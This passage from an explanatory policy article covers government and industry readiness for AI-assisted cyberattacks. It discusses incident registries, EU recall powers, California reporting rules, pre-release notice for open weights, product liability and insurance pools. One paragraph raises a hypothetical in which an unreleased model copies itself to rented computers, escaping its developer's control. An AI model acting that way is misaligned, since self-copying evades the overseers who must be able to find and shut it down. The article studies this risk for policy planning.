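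Other fields have parts of such a system. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a set time, and nuclear operators and governments use a standard scale to describe accidents. Those arrangements developed over decades, often after disasters. With AI, there may be less time to learn that way, and accidents are harder to classify.

Companies also have reasons to keep their plans vague, because a precise promise limits what they can do later. Mengesha proposes rewarding good filings with access to public computing power or government contracts, and making companies post a bond that they lose if they fail to act as promised. Without such penalties, the registry could fill with plans that nobody has funded. Regular exercises would also help by testing whether the person named in a plan can be reached.

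### What governments can order

The EU has the strongest specific powers of the governments considered here. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine developers that refuse. A recall would work for a model on a company's own servers, but for published weights it could remove only the official copies, so the Commission has to act before publication for a recall to do much good.

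US government powers mostly concern information. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, but the law does not let the state block a release. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of some closed models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the framework does not yet cover open models, which nobody can withdraw once released.

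Governments would mostly have to respond under general emergency laws. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act, for example, lets ministers make temporary regulations in a serious emergency. But a broad power may be of little use if officials have not prepared. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself to rented computers. In that case, someone has to notice, one agency has to take charge, and that agency needs the legal power and technical contacts to have the right machines shut down.

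Governments could add a modest requirement that developers give notice before they publish the weights of a model above a cyber threshold. Sixty days' notice, with access to the model for people who maintain important software, would add two months to the buffer. The rule would not bind developers in countries without it, though Z.ai's voluntary two-week wait suggests that some Chinese companies might cooperate.

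### Who pays for the harm that remains?

The person who misuses a model should pay for the damage, but investigators may never find the attacker, and few criminals could cover the losses from a week-long shutdown of a region's hospitals. Victims will therefore seek compensation from companies. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member countries must apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. It allows claims by injured patients but not by hospitals seeking to recover their own losses. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, an exemption that may cover some open-weight models.

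It will often be difficult to prove that a particular AI model caused the damage from a cyberattack, especially if the attacker ran the model privately. A victim may have a better case against the company that sold the flawed software, since investigators can examine what the attacker broke into. The risk of being sued gives software makers a reason to repair flaws faster, but it does little to make AI developers careful about publishing model weights.

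Insurance spreads losses well when they strike different customers at different times. An attack on a flaw in widely used software can hit thousands of customers on the same day, so insurers limit what they cover. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required insurers in its market to exclude the most severe state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies. An AI-assisted attack could leave victims arguing with their insurers about who was behind it.

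The American nuclear industry offers one model for sharing larger losses. Each operator has to buy insurance, and after a major accident all of them contribute to a common pool. Leading AI developers could do the same, with higher contributions from companies that publish the weights of dangerous models. Developers would probably object to paying for a rival's recklessness, and a foreign developer that refused to join could still cause a major loss.

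Victims or taxpayers pay for whatever losses developers and insurers do not cover. The climate loss-and-damage fund had not approved any requests four years after governments created it, which shows the risk of leaving the rules until people need the money. Governments could decide now who may claim after an AI-assisted attack, what proof claimants need, and how quickly a hospital should receive its first payment.
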